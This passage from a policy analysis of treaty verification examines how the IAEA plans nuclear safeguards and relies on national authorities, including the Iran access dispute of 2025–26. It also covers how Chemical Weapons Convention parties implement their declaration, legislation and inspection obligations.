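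The agency tests whether a list is complete by comparing it with information that the national office did not prepare. For example, older radiotherapy machines may contain depleted uranium as shielding, so analysts can check a state's reported stocks of that metal against a directory of the world's radiotherapy centres. If two countries do research together, the agency compares their declarations about it. It also reads scientific papers, trade data and company websites, and buys satellite images.

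Some information comes from other governments' intelligence services, and this source has caused most of the trouble. A government may reasonably fear that a rival will give the agency false information. In the early 2000s the agency examined information that the United States was using to justify invading Iraq, and quickly concluded that it was "not authentic". The IAEA describes such intelligence as a very small part of the information it uses, and acknowledges that some of it has lacked credibility. Even so, intelligence is among the few sources that can reveal an undeclared building.

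Most of the paperwork the IAEA receives still comes from nuclear accounting. In 2014 it was receiving around 700,000 entries in accounting reports and about 2,100 declarations under Additional Protocols each year.

The agency words its annual conclusions to match what it could check. If a state has only a comprehensive agreement, the agency concludes at most that declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. If the state also has an Additional Protocol in force, the agency can draw the "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. It must first evaluate everything it knows about the state, visit further places where necessary, and address every anomaly and inconsistency. These steps give it more confidence that the state has no secret plants, so it can then inspect the declared ones less intensively, under what are called integrated safeguards.

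### The state-level approach

For many years inspectors planned their work from the Safeguards Criteria, a kind of checklist with a chapter for each type of facility. Two similar reactors received similar inspections even if one was in a country that could also enrich uranium and the other was in a country with no other nuclear industry. The agency has gradually replaced this method with planning safeguards around everything a state has and can do, an approach it has called the state-level concept since 2004.

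A team of agency staff, the state evaluation group, begins with an acquisition path analysis, which works out the technically plausible ways the state could obtain one significant quantity of material suitable for a bomb, and how long each would take. One path might start with used fuel from a declared reactor and continue in a secret plant that extracts the plutonium. Inspectors can cover the first step by counting and sealing fuel assemblies, but for the second they have to search for signs of the plant. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) divides paths into near term (two years or less), medium term (two to five years) and long term (five years or more). The agency does more verification on shorter paths and on those that involve more sensitive material.

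The agency then adapts its plan to the state by means of six "state-specific factors". Its 2014 document describes the list as exhaustive.

| Factor | What the agency looks at |
|---|---|
| Safeguards agreement and latest conclusion | Whether an Additional Protocol is in force, and whether the agency has drawn the broader conclusion |
| Nuclear fuel cycle and technical capabilities | Plants, flows of material, research, ability to build enrichment or reprocessing technology |
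| Technical capabilities of the state or regional system | National inspections, verification equipment, quality of accounting data |
| Measures the agency can use in the state | Whether remote monitoring or unannounced inspection is feasible |
| Cooperation | Punctual reports, access, visas, answers to questions |
| The agency's experience in the state | Unresolved anomalies, power cuts, local security |

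In assessing a state system, the agency asks whether the national authority carries out its own inspections or audits, whether it owns and uses verification equipment, whether plants have quality assurance that meets international standards, and whether the accounting data meet international targets for accuracy. The agency can check the accuracy of the data itself. When inspectors remeasure an operator's material to check the reported figures, statisticians can separate the operator's errors from the inspectors' own. The result feeds into the assessment of the state system and is much better evidence of accuracy than a procedures manual.

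A capable state system can save the IAEA work, for instance when the two inspect jointly or the agency uses national inspection data. But the state's fuel cycle determines which paths to nuclear material for a weapon the agency must cover, and it must cover all of them however good the state's accounts are.

The IAEA also says it "is not assessing the performance" of the state system in meeting national requirements. It looks only for assurance that the information it receives is good. An authority that never fined an operator could therefore score well if its figures were accurate. When the IAEA, the oldest and best-equipped verification body of this kind, plans its inspections, it does not try to find out whether national regulators enforce their own rules.

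### Is this grading under another name?

The state-level concept met little opposition until June 2012, when several governments challenged it at a Board meeting. Russia's delegation later accused the agency's staff of deciding on safeguards approaches "behind closed doors". A 2013 report by the Director General intensified the dispute, partly because the officials who presented it gave contradictory answers about its terms.

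Much of the argument concerned the state-specific factors. Some states complained that judging national systems by their technical capabilities discriminated against developing countries, which are the least likely to have advanced ones. One country that was about to receive integrated safeguards feared that it might lose both these and its broader conclusion if the agency judged its system inadequate. Critics also thought "cooperation" was too vague to measure and suspected that it would allow political judgements. They could fairly ask how sending fewer inspectors to a better office and more to a worse one differs from grading them.

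The agency spent much of the following year consulting member states, and replied at length in the 2014 document. It maintained that the factors are technical and factual, and pointed out that it had used such considerations for decades. Its report for 1978 summarized a detailed analysis of how effective state systems were. None of the factors is a minimum standard that a state must meet to obtain or keep a broader conclusion. The agency defines cooperation by things such as when reports arrive and whether inspectors get their visas. Mayhew considers these measurable because documents record the dates of most of them.

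Mayhew adds that a weak system should bring a state more technical help as well as more inspections. He concedes to the critics that if a national system were poor and the agency lacked the resources to make up for it in a particular year, the agency might in theory be unable to draw or reaffirm the broader conclusion. He thinks a lasting disadvantage is unlikely, because the agency has its own interest in fixing the problem.

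The critics were right that the factor amounts to a rating with consequences. States had accepted this in paragraph 81 of INFCIRC/153, and it would be odd for the agency to inspect states with careful and careless accounting in the same way. Secrecy is a better reason to complain. Bytchkov and Cooley, in *IAEA Safeguards System*, a paper from a dialogue between Russian and American experts, point out that the agency does not show its approach for a state even to that state. A government that suspects it was rated poorly therefore cannot check. When the paper was written, nobody independent had assessed how well the approaches worked, and Bytchkov and Cooley found it unclear how the agency assessed the factors and applied them to an individual country.

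The agency has since tried to make its judgements more uniform. Outside experts helped it define a model secret plant with standard processing times, so that different teams would estimate the length of a path in the same way. It also now sets common targets for how thoroughly inspectors must cover each kind of path. By June 2025 it had applied the revised method to 45 states that had the broader conclusion. For almost all of them, the expected number of annual visits and other field activities stayed the same or fell. The IAEA calls the results "consistent, well documented, and reproducible". This partly answers the charge of arbitrariness, but the agency is assessing its own method and the results remain confidential.

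### Sharing the work with Euratom and ABACC

The agency relies most on other inspectors when they work for a regional body. In 1992 it agreed on a "New Partnership Approach" with Euratom, which replaced much of their earlier parallel inspection. The two inspectorates began to plan inspections together and to share equipment and laboratory work. This allowed one inspector to do a job that did not need two, though each inspectorate still draws its own conclusions.

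Argentina and Brazil created the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC) in 1991, after years of worrying about each other's nuclear programmes. Brazilian inspectors check Argentine plants and Argentine inspectors check Brazilian ones. A safeguards agreement among the two countries, ABACC and the IAEA adds verification by the IAEA. As with Euratom, a government that wanted to cheat alone would have to deceive its neighbour's inspectors, but these cross-inspections would not guard against two governments cheating together.

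For 2019, the IAEA drew the broader conclusion for 25 of the 26 Euratom members without nuclear weapons, all except Cyprus, and used integrated safeguards in those 25. For Argentina and Brazil, it concluded only that declared material remained in peaceful activities. This was because neither country had an Additional Protocol, not because of any fault in ABACC's accounting. Without an Additional Protocol, the agency cannot give credible assurance about undeclared activities, however good the regional inspectors are.

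### Weaknesses in state systems

The IAEA's annual safeguards report for 2019 contains an unusually frank account of how state systems perform. The agency restricts these reports to its member states and normally publishes only a statement of conclusions with some background, but this one has since become public. It covers 183 states where the agency applied safeguards.

The most serious finding was that in 20 states with at least one facility under safeguards, the national authority had limited ability to validate operators' data before sending it to the IAEA. Some authorities lacked legal powers, staff, technical skill or independence from the operators, and some states had no national authority.

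Operators generally met international standards when they measured material in bulk, such as powder or liquid. But at 21 material balance areas, the agency found bias, poor measurements or poor accounting practice, and the quantities of material unaccounted for, or the trends in them, were too large to dismiss as chance. It found no indication of diversion. A biased scale is a likely explanation for such a discrepancy, but it is still a problem because a real loss is easier to hide at a plant that regularly has discrepancies.

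Nuclear laws and regulations did not sufficiently cover safeguards in about a quarter of states, ten of which had a facility under safeguards. A quarter of the states with a small quantities protocol, an arrangement for countries with little or no nuclear material, had no contact person who responded to the agency.

Late and missing reports were common. In 2019 the agency received declarations under the Additional Protocol from about 80% of the states that should have made them. Sixteen states had never sent their first one. In each of the previous seven years, more than 30% of states with a protocol had problems with these declarations, and in more than half of those states the problems persisted.

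Other difficulties concerned inspectors' access rather than bookkeeping. Three states kept inspectors out of certain areas inside declared facilities. Their authorities said these areas held no nuclear material, but the inspectors wanted to confirm that. One of these cases was resolved during the year. About a fifth of states restricted or delayed their acceptance of particular inspectors, and about a tenth caused problems over visas.

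The agency reported "only modest improvements" in the effectiveness of national authorities over recent years. It had started a new scheme for 19 states that had not yet sent a first inventory or a first protocol declaration, and by the end of the year two of them had sent one. It still found nothing that it judged to be a proliferation concern. That is plausible, since many of these states have hardly any nuclear material. The finding also suggests that the agency can make up for weak state systems with its own work, though this takes staff time and money.

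The discussion of these failings gives numbers of states but seldom names them. Bytchkov and Cooley criticise the annual reports for including little about how well individual states meet their obligations, which leaves other governments unable to judge whether the conclusions are sound. Naming the offenders would put pressure on them, but it might also make small national offices less willing to admit that they need help.

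The agency has kept the corresponding reports for later years restricted, so outsiders cannot tell whether the figure of 20 states has risen or fallen. Diplomats' remarks contain a few hints. In June 2026, Japan's Permanent Mission in Vienna noted the "areas of difficulty" in its statement on the report for 2025 and called on states to deal with delayed or missing reports.

### Advice and assistance

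A state that wants an outside opinion of its system can request a mission from the IAEA Safeguards and SSAC Advisory Service (ISSAS), which began such visits in 2004. A mission usually lasts three to seven days. It is not an inspection, and the team gives its report, with recommendations, to the state. In its *Progress brief* on a related assistance programme, the IAEA lists six areas that a mission examines with national officials:

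- laws and regulations
- nuclear material accounting, control and reporting
- export and import controls
- the authority's information system
- national inspections and help for IAEA inspectors
- resources, recruitment and training

These missions are the closest the agency comes to reviewing a national regulator as a regulator. A state has some reason to be candid because it requests the mission and receives the results. But the same arrangement lets a government hide its weaknesses by never inviting a team, and means that other governments may learn nothing from a mission to their neighbour.

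The assistance programme is the Comprehensive Capacity-Building Initiative for SSACs and SRAs (COMPASS), which the agency launched in 2020. Seven states took part in the pilot from September 2020 to March 2023: Guatemala, Jordan, Malaysia, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye and Uzbekistan. All seven adopted new laws, regulations or procedures. Bangladesh, Bolivia, Cameroon and Ghana joined in January 2024 for a cycle that runs to 2026. An ISSAS mission identifies what each state needs, and the agency then agrees a work plan with the state and looks for partner countries with suitable experience. In 2024 the agency delivered 16 activities, including a review of Ghana's nuclear law and a mock inspection at the Rooppur nuclear power plant in Bangladesh.

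Five of these eleven states (Bangladesh, Ghana, Jordan, Türkiye and Uzbekistan) had received the broader conclusion for 2019, meaning the agency was satisfied that all their nuclear material was in peaceful use. They still wanted help with their accounting systems, so the broader conclusion evidently does not guarantee good regulation.

COMPASS depends mainly on voluntary contributions rather than the agency's regular budget. By the time of the progress brief, nine member states had funded the current cycle, including Saudi Arabia, which had itself received help in the pilot. The program has covered eleven countries in six years, a modest number compared with the 20 whose authorities could barely check their operators' data in 2019. The agency evaluates progress internally each quarter against each state's work plan, and intends to study over the longer term whether the improvements last.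 New laws and trained staff are useful, but only such a study could show whether the authorities now catch errors they used to miss.

### When the agency draws no conclusion

The IAEA reports that it carried out more than 3,000 verification activities in the field in 2024, at over 1,300 facilities and other locations. It applied safeguards for 190 states and drew conclusions for 175 of them. The other 15 had the original version of the small quantities protocol.

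The original small quantities protocol, from 1974, suspends most of the normal safeguards procedures for a state with minimal nuclear activities. The state need not send the IAEA a first inventory of its nuclear material, and the agency cannot inspect to check that the state has as little as it claims. In 2005 the Board approved a revised text that restores the inventory requirement and the agency's right to inspect, and is not available to a state that has or plans a nuclear facility. Each state had to agree to the change individually, and many were slow to do so.

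At the end of 2019, 32 states still had the old text, and the agency drew a conclusion about declared material for them anyway. It has since stopped doing so. In its 2025 report to member states, the agency explains that it has no sound basis for a conclusion without a first inventory or a right to verify, and that states have had long enough since 2005 to change. By 30 June 2025, the number with the old text had fallen to 13. Six states had amended or cancelled theirs in the previous twelve months, compared with an average of about two a year between 2013 and 2019. The agency's refusal to draw conclusions may have encouraged them, though diplomatic pressure and offers of help also played a part.

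The agency withholds its conclusion about a country with an old protocol because it has no means of checking, even though the country may have nothing to hide and a conscientious official in charge. It does not treat the state's silence as evidence of compliance. This is stricter and much more honest than its earlier practice.

For 2025 the agency drew the broader conclusion for 75 states, six more than for 2019, according to the *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026). It was still evaluating another 63 states with an Additional Protocol in force, and at the rate of increase since 2019, most of them will wait a long time for the conclusion.

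States can also lose the broader conclusion because of events that have little to do with their accounts. Libya lost it for 2019 because the agency could not reach all the relevant locations during the civil war. Ukraine again did not receive it for 2025, although the agency did draw the narrower conclusion. The European Union says conditions outside Ukraine's control prevent inspectors from verifying some of its declared material, and praises the Ukrainian authorities' cooperation.

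### Iran, 2025 to 2026

In Iran the agency lost access to material it had previously verified. Israel attacked several Iranian nuclear facilities between 13 and 24 June 2025, and the United States attacked three on 22 June, as the IAEA recounts in its June 2026 report on the country. By November 2025 the IAEA had inspected many of the facilities that had not been attacked, but it had not returned to the bombed ones.

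This limited access did not last. The Institute for Science and International Security (2026), a think tank in Washington, quotes the IAEA as saying it had "stopped conducting verification activities in Iran" after 28 February 2026, when a second round of fighting began. In June 2026 the IAEA told its Board that the Bushehr nuclear power plant was the only place in Iran where it could effectively carry out its duties under the safeguards agreement.

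The missing material includes 440 kg of highly enriched uranium, which the agency has been unable to verify since June 2025. Before the attacks it had reported enrichment of up to 60%. At that level, 440 kg contains about 264 kg of uranium-235, more than ten times the 25 kg that counts as a significant quantity for highly enriched uranium. The agency has an opening inventory but no closing one, so it cannot calculate the material unaccounted for. Better bookkeeping in Tehran would not fix this without an on-site inspection.

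The agency therefore drew no conclusion for 2025 about material that Iran had previously declared at several facilities. The Australian Permanent Mission to the United Nations in Vienna noted in *Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) that this material included the stock of highly enriched uranium. The obstacle was the loss of access rather than a lack of accounting skill, but older disputes had already strained the relationship. The agency also complained that Iran was not engaging with it on unresolved safeguards questions.

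Iran told the agency in November 2026 that talks on monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat of attack, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed while it is under threat* (2026). It also affirmed its "firm commitment" to resume full safeguards once legal and practical conditions allow. The European Union replies that Iran may not suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances. Iran's fear of further attacks is reasonable after two rounds of them, but the agreement contains no substitute for inspection, and the agency cannot give other governments assurance based on a promise to resume safeguards later.

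On 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran at the Board of "stonewalling", as Murphy (2026) reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*. By then the agency was also "increasingly concerned" about an enrichment plant at Isfahan, according to a confidential report that Reuters described in *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Iran declared the plant in 2025 but has never let inspectors in, so the agency has been unable to establish what is inside.

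## National Authorities under the Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 to 2026

The Chemical Weapons Convention depends even more than nuclear safeguards on what governments do at home. Nuclear inspectors monitor a few materials at a limited number of sites, while the chemical industry is far larger and many of its ordinary products are also ingredients of weapons. States began signing the convention in January 1993, and it took effect on 29 April 1997. By July 2025 it had 193 parties.

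### What Articles VI and VII require

Article I forbids states to develop, make, stockpile or use chemical weapons. Article VII requires each party to prohibit people and companies from doing anything the convention forbids to the state, and to punish violations under criminal law. The law must cover the party's nationals wherever they are, so that a chemist cannot avoid prosecution by making nerve agent abroad. Parties must also give each other legal assistance, name a National Authority, and inform the OPCW of the laws and administrative measures they have adopted.

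Article VI, which deals with legitimate industry, requires each party to ensure that people within its jurisdiction make, trade and use toxic chemicals and their precursors (the ingredients for making them) only for purposes that the convention allows. This applies to every toxic chemical, whether or not the convention lists it. In February 2026, for example, five European governments concluded that someone had poisoned the late Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny with epibatidine, a toxin first found in a frog. The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) explains that any toxic chemical used to kill or harm people is a chemical weapon, whether it came from an animal or a laboratory.

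Routine reporting requires specific lists of chemicals, so the convention's Annex on Chemicals contains three, called schedules. Schedule 1 contains chemicals with very few peaceful uses, including nerve agents, blister agents and toxins such as ricin. Schedules 2 and 3 contain chemicals with more industrial uses, and companies often make those in Schedule 3 in large quantities. Parties must also declare plants that make other organic chemicals in bulk, because some of these plants could switch to making weapons.

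### A year at the British National Authority

Britain's National Authority is part of the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero. Its powers come from the Chemical Weapons Act 1996, which obliges companies, universities and individuals who work with the relevant chemicals to supply information and admit OPCW inspectors. According to the department's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026), the authority collects data from about 350 organisations a year through a secure online database and sends its declarations to the OPCW through another secure system.

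The authority's year follows the convention's deadlines. In February 2025 it reported on old chemical weapons, which date from before 1946 and still turn up in Britain, and on how many the government had destroyed in 2024. On 18 March, about two weeks before the deadline, it declared the chemical industry's activities in 2024. On 4 April it reported on Britain's programme for defence against chemical weapons. In August it declared the activities it expected in 2026 at the country's one Schedule 1 facility, and in September those it expected at plants handling Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals. All of these declarations were on time.

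Most organisations that report to the British authority handle only small amounts of chemicals. In 2025, 253 of them supplied figures for the Aggregate National Data, a set of national totals for Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals. The OPCW receives the totals but not each company's figures, so only the British authority could notice a suspicious one. Larger activities require a declaration for the individual site.

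| Category | British organisations declaring in 2025 | OPCW inspections in Britain, 2025 | OPCW inspections worldwide, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 1 | 1 | 11 |
| Schedule 2 | 9 | 0 | 49 |
| Schedule 3 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Other organic chemicals | 66 | 3 | 130 |

The last category covers plants that make more than 200 tonnes of such chemicals a year, or 30 tonnes if the chemicals contain phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine. The number of British organisations in it has fallen from 153 in 1998 to 66.

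Licensing gives the authority more direct control over the most dangerous chemicals. In 2025 it licensed 11 organisations to possess and use Schedule 1 chemicals for pharmaceutical, medical or research purposes, and allowed two of them to produce the chemicals too. Licence holders report each year how much they have made and used. The convention limits each country to one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total, and a government could hardly guarantee that it was within the limit without knowing who has them. Britain received one shipment of a Schedule 1 chemical from another party in 2025, and the authority notified the OPCW in advance, as required.

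OPCW inspectors came to Britain five times in 2025. Besides the four visits in the table, they inspected a facility that stores and destroys old chemical weapons at Porton Down, the government's defence laboratory. The convention allows the host state to escort inspection teams. The escorts help inspectors get what they need and can keep them away from commercial or military secrets unrelated to the visit. At one chemical plant, the inspectors took samples and analysed them to check whether the work there matched the declaration. All five inspections ended without unresolved issues, and the department reports that the OPCW acknowledged the sites' "first-class co-operation".

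Britain appears to have a competent authority that files on time. But the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero gives no figures for prosecutions, refused licences or the authority's own checks on companies' data. Parliament therefore learns much more about the authority's dealings with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons than about how it treats companies that break the rules.

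### Inspections and late declarations

The OPCW carried out 200 industry inspections in 39 countries in 2025, meeting its target for the year. It planned 210 for 2026 and 241 for 2027. Like the IAEA's independent measurements, an inspection gives the OPCW evidence independent of the National Authority, but most plants rarely receive one. In Britain, the 66 organisations in the largest category received three visits, about one for every 22 organisations. Because operators cannot know which plants the inspectors will choose, they all have some reason to report accurately, but a company willing to take a small risk might go unvisited for many years.

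Even this level of inspection is uncertain. By 10 March 2026 inspectors had completed 45 of the year's 210 planned visits, which was on schedule, but the OPCW warned that insecurity, travel costs and restrictions in several countries might stop it from completing the rest. *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026) reported on 23 November that the OPCW was short a quarter of its €83 million annual budget, largely because of unpaid US contributions. Sabrina Dallafior, the new Director-General, told her staff that operations would pause in December.

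Late declarations are easier to detect, since the OPCW only has to check the date. The OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026) lists 66 parties that declared their 2025 activities by the deadline of 31 March 2026, and another six that declared on time that they had none. The year before, the figures were 69 and seven, and 21 parties with activities to declare missed the deadline.

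Belgium, Iraq and Latvia were only one day late with their declarations in 2025, and four others were late by eight days or less. At the other extreme, Kuwait's declaration for 2024 arrived on 30 March 2026, almost a year late. Weak legislation does not explain most of the delays, since 15 of the 21 late parties, including Belgium, Denmark and Singapore, have laws that the OPCW counts as covering all the basic requirements. Kenya and Libya, which the OPCW listed that July as having no implementing law, both declared on time. A national authority can evidently collect some figures from companies without a law compelling them to answer, but it can do little if they refuse.

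The dates do not show whether a party had more to declare. By March 2026, 101 parties had sent the OPCW declarations for 2024, including those that reported no activity, and the other 92 had sent nothing. Many of the 92 have hardly any chemical industry and probably had nothing to report, but a country where nobody has looked for declarable plants would also send nothing. As in the nuclear case, a declaration can be correct but incomplete, and the OPCW can make far fewer visits than there are factories.

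The OPCW's own powers are also narrow when a government is accused of using chemical weapons. The convention allows challenge inspections at short notice, but only if another party requests one, and none did in the convention's first 25 years. Sudan has legislation that meets all the basic requirements, and in February 2025 it declared on time that it had no relevant activities. The OPCW has also expressed serious concern about allegations that chemical weapons have been used in Sudan's civil war. By March 2026 it had received no sufficiently substantiated request to do more, and it said that it "has no authority to act on its own initiative" in such situations. The allegations may be false, but Sudan's legislation and timely declaration are not evidence of that.

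### Imports and exports that do not match

When a company in one country sells a scheduled chemical to a company in another, both governments should report the transfer. For Schedule 1 chemicals, both must notify the OPCW in advance, normally by at least 30 days, so the OPCW can compare the two notices for each shipment. For Schedules 2 and 3, the OPCW mostly has annual national totals to compare. If the totals differ, at least one is wrong or incomplete, but the difference seldom shows which.

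A mismatch can have many innocent causes. If a ship leaves in December and docks in January, the exporter and the importer may count its cargo in different years. Countries may also set different minimum quantities for reporting. Britain has no minimum for Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals, so its total may include shipments that a trading partner's rules let it ignore. Suppose Britain reports exporting 12 tonnes of a chemical to a country that reports importing only 9. The missing 3 tonnes might be dozens of small orders, or one large delivery that disappeared on the way. The OPCW can ask both National Authorities to explain, but it relies on them to go through customs records and companies' invoices.

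The comparison works badly if one of the two governments cannot make its companies report. By July 2025, 134 parties had told the OPCW that their laws fully covered the reporting of Schedule 3 chemical transfers, and 11 had said that their laws partly covered it. In the other 48, an importer may have no legal duty to tell the government what it bought. An exporting country with good records may then be the OPCW's only source of information about the trade.

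Countries with experienced authorities have mismatches too. The OPCW (2025) describes a meeting at which 28 participants from 16 countries, including Britain, France, Germany, Switzerland and the United States, exchanged methods of finding and resolving them. These governments have far more staff than most, so the reporting system itself must be partly to blame. Mismatches are therefore a useful reason to ask questions but a poor measure of how well a government enforces the law. A country with careless officials and hardly any chemical trade could also have fewer of them than Germany.

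### Taking a state's word about its laws

The OPCW relies mainly on what each government reports about its own laws and penalties, whereas plants and shipments leave some evidence outside the government's files. In March 2025 the OPCW asked every party to update a table of its implementing measures, and 136 had replied by the end of July. It left the previous entry unchanged for most of the others. The OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025) acknowledges that the system rests on self-reporting.

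Some of the entries are therefore old. The OPCW counts Kiribati and Niue among the countries whose laws cover all the basic requirements, although neither has sent an update since 2010. The last updates from the Comoros and Lesotho date from 2011 and 2012. All four countries last reported before the parties agreed the present criteria in 2013. Their laws may still be adequate, but the OPCW has no recent information from their governments to confirm it.

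The OPCW examines the texts it receives. It has reviewed some parties' laws to see how they define a chemical weapon, and it asks questions when an answer contradicts an earlier one. Several governments reported in 2025 that their laws covered less than they had previously claimed, and some changed their answers again after the OPCW contacted them. The OPCW thinks this is partly due to poor record-keeping. Some countries do not fully know their own law on the subject, and a National Authority may not hear about changes that other ministries make. The OPCW's online form now gives access to a party's earlier answers, which makes contradictions easier to spot. In 2025, 40% of replies came through the form.

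Although 166 parties report having implementing legislation, only 159 have supplied the text of any of their measures, so for at least seven countries the OPCW is relying on a statement that a law exists. Where it has the text, a lawyer can check whether the law includes penalties, but not whether a court has ever imposed one. The 1540 matrix has a similar weakness.

### The 2003 action plan and the 2013 criteria

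In the convention's early years many governments ratified it and did little else. On 24 October 2003 the Conference of the States Parties, the annual meeting of all members, adopted a plan of action to correct this. The conference asked parties without the necessary laws to adopt them by its November 2005 session, though it set no penalty for missing that date, and to send the full texts to the OPCW. It also asked parties with more experience to help the others.

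Many countries missed the deadline, and the conference adopted further decisions in 2004, 2005, 2007, 2008 and 2009. The 2009 decision urged the remaining parties to name a National Authority, encouraged them to accept help, and invited the OPCW's staff to publish annual progress reports. These reports are probably the effort's most lasting result, because they name countries, which the IAEA's reports seldom do.

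By 2013 the parties considered the criteria for measuring progress "obsolete and ineffective", and agreed on new ones. The new criteria separate the "initial measures", the minimum described earlier for a country with no chemical weapons and no plants to declare, from additional measures for countries that have plants to declare. The OPCW places each party in one of three groups, according to whether its legislation covers all, some or none of the initial measures.

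The change was sensible because a Pacific island with no chemical industry does not need rules for licensing a nerve-agent laboratory, and the OPCW can direct its help better if it knows exactly which provisions a country is missing. Still, the criteria measure only whether a provision exists, not whether anyone uses it.

The figures for the additional measures are harder to interpret. The OPCW puts 126 parties in the group that has adopted one or more of them, but this group includes countries that have reported no declarable plants, while some countries with plants have reported no such measures. The figures for individual measures show the gaps better. For instance, 118 parties report laws that fully guarantee inspectors access to plants, up from 95 in 2013.

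The OPCW's figures for 2013 may not be comparable with later ones. That year it recorded 177 parties as having rules for the initial declarations of industrial plants, although only 142 had reported any implementing legislation. The number with such rules has since fallen to 159. It is unlikely that so many countries repealed their rules, so the OPCW was probably counting something different in 2013.

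### The results in July 2025

The main totals are more consistent, and they show slow progress.

| Parties that have | 2013 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported implementing legislation | 142 | 164 | 166 |
| Legislation covering all initial measures | 107 | 128 | 130 |
| Legislation covering some initial measures | 35 | 36 | 36 |
| Reported no legislation | 47 | 29 | 27 |
| Supplied the text of some or all measures | 130 | 157 | 159 |

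The number of parties whose laws cover all the initial measures rose by 23 in twelve years, or about two a year. At that rate the other 63 would need more than thirty years. Not every increase comes from a new law, because the count also depends on what the OPCW knows about each party's laws. In 2025 the OPCW added two countries, the Philippines and Samoa, after reviewing their latest submissions and other information about their laws.

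In July 2025, Somalia was the only one of the convention's 193 parties without a National Authority. Fewer parties have the full criminal law in place, with 153 reporting that they have fully prohibited chemical weapons and 150 that they have corresponding penalties. Prosecutors in most countries could therefore charge someone who made sarin, even where the government has no proper system for tracking the ingredients.

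Nearly all the parties whose laws do not cover every initial measure are in Africa, Asia, or Latin America and the Caribbean. The laws cover every initial measure in 25 of 52 parties in Africa, 38 of 56 in Asia, and 18 of 33 in Latin America and the Caribbean, compared with all 23 in Eastern Europe. In the group of Western European and other states, 3 of the 29 parties (Andorra, Iceland and San Marino) still do not have laws covering every initial measure.

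Of the 27 parties with no reported law, 25 have told the OPCW at some point that they were drafting one. But the OPCW's entry recording Equatorial Guinea's draft dates from 2007, and The Gambia, Niger and Somalia have abandoned their old drafts and intend to start again. Only nine of the 27 answered the OPCW's request for an update in 2025, so it has the least information about the countries where its help would be most useful.

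A law can also become outdated. In November 2019 the conference approved additions to Schedule 1, including the Novichok group of nerve agents, one of which had poisoned several people in and around Salisbury, England, in 2018. The additions took effect on 7 June 2020. Five years later the OPCW recorded only 82 parties as having implemented them and another 12 as doing so. The remaining 99 had either not acted or not told the OPCW. At least 48 of the 130 parties in the top group were therefore not on record as having updated their lists. Even in Eastern Europe, the OPCW could confirm updates for only 12 of 23 parties.

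Some countries' laws refer directly to the convention's schedules, so a change made in The Hague can take effect without further action. Other countries copy the schedules into a statute, a regulation or a national control list, which someone then has to amend. In a country with an outdated copy, making a Novichok agent as a weapon would probably still be a crime, because the general ban covers all toxic chemicals. But the rules on licensing and reporting, which would allow officials to discover the agent before anyone used it, might not apply.

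### Does help or pressure explain the progress?

The American lawyers Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued in *On Compliance* (1993) that governments generally intend to keep the treaties they join, and that when they fail to, it is usually because the obligations are unclear, they lack capacity, or change takes time. They considered sanctions costly and rarely suitable, so they thought international bodies should rely on information, discussion and practical help.

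In their 1996 reply, *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?*, the political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom suggested that compliance is often high because treaties ask for little more than governments would have done anyway. When an agreement requires a real sacrifice, a government gains by cheating, so others need the means to punish it.

The OPCW has mostly followed the approach the Chayeses recommended. In the year to July 2025 it commented on the draft or existing laws of six countries and brought 23 African countries together to practise arguing for legislation. It also arranged exchanges between authorities, pairing India with Kenya, Malaysia with Sri Lanka, and the United States with Guatemala. The number of parties answering its annual request rose from 53 in 2014 to 140 in 2024, and the OPCW thinks its reminders and requests for clarification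 may have contributed. The convention allows the conference to restrict a party's rights, but it has not used this power against countries merely for lacking a law, so such penalties cannot explain why 23 more parties now cover all the initial measures.

This does not refute Downs and his co-authors, because most of the obligations require governments to give up little. A government that has no chemical industry and wants no chemical weapons gives up nothing by banning them. Compliance also declines as the task becomes harder. 192 parties have named an authority, 130 have laws covering all the initial measures, and 82 have confirmed the additions of 2020. The Chayeses would expect the same pattern, since harder tasks require more lawyers and officials, so the totals alone are not enough to show which theory is right.

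Comparisons between individual countries suggest that lack of capacity is not a complete explanation. Iceland and Kuwait can afford lawyers, yet their laws cover only some of the initial measures, while those of Burundi and Madagascar cover all of them. The OPCW lists more pressing priorities first among the reasons for delay. It also lists elections, poor coordination between ministries and frequent staff changes, and says that only "a few countries" report lacking the technical expertise to draft a law. One of its programmes therefore tries to persuade politicians. In July 2025 it brought a delegation from the Marshall Islands, including three members of parliament, to The Hague to discuss their country's draft bill.

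Resolution 1540 may also have contributed, because it has required similar laws from all states since 2004. A new statute is therefore not necessarily the result of the OPCW's work. The convention also bars its parties from selling Schedule 2 chemicals to countries outside it, which gives those countries a reason to join but does not push members to pass legislation.

Help and persuasion probably account for much of the progress in countries that were willing to act and needed a draft law or a reminder. They have achieved much less with the 18 countries that have no reported law and did not answer the OPCW in 2025. A proper test of the two theories would compare countries that received help with similar ones that did not. It would also need figures on prosecutions and inspections, because the theories differ over conduct and the OPCW's totals cover legislation. Neither theory gives much reason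 to expect technical assistance to stop a government that wants chemical weapons.

### Syria before and after December 2024

Syria joined the convention in 2013, during its civil war, and Bashar al-Assad's government agreed to declare and destroy its chemical weapons. The OPCW's staff soon found gaps and contradictions in its declarations, and from 2014 onwards they identified 26 unresolved issues. These involved large quantities of chemical agents and munitions that Syria might not have declared or that inspectors could not verify. The OPCW's official channel for answers was Syria's National Authority, which the convention requires and which worked for the government that was hiding the weapons.

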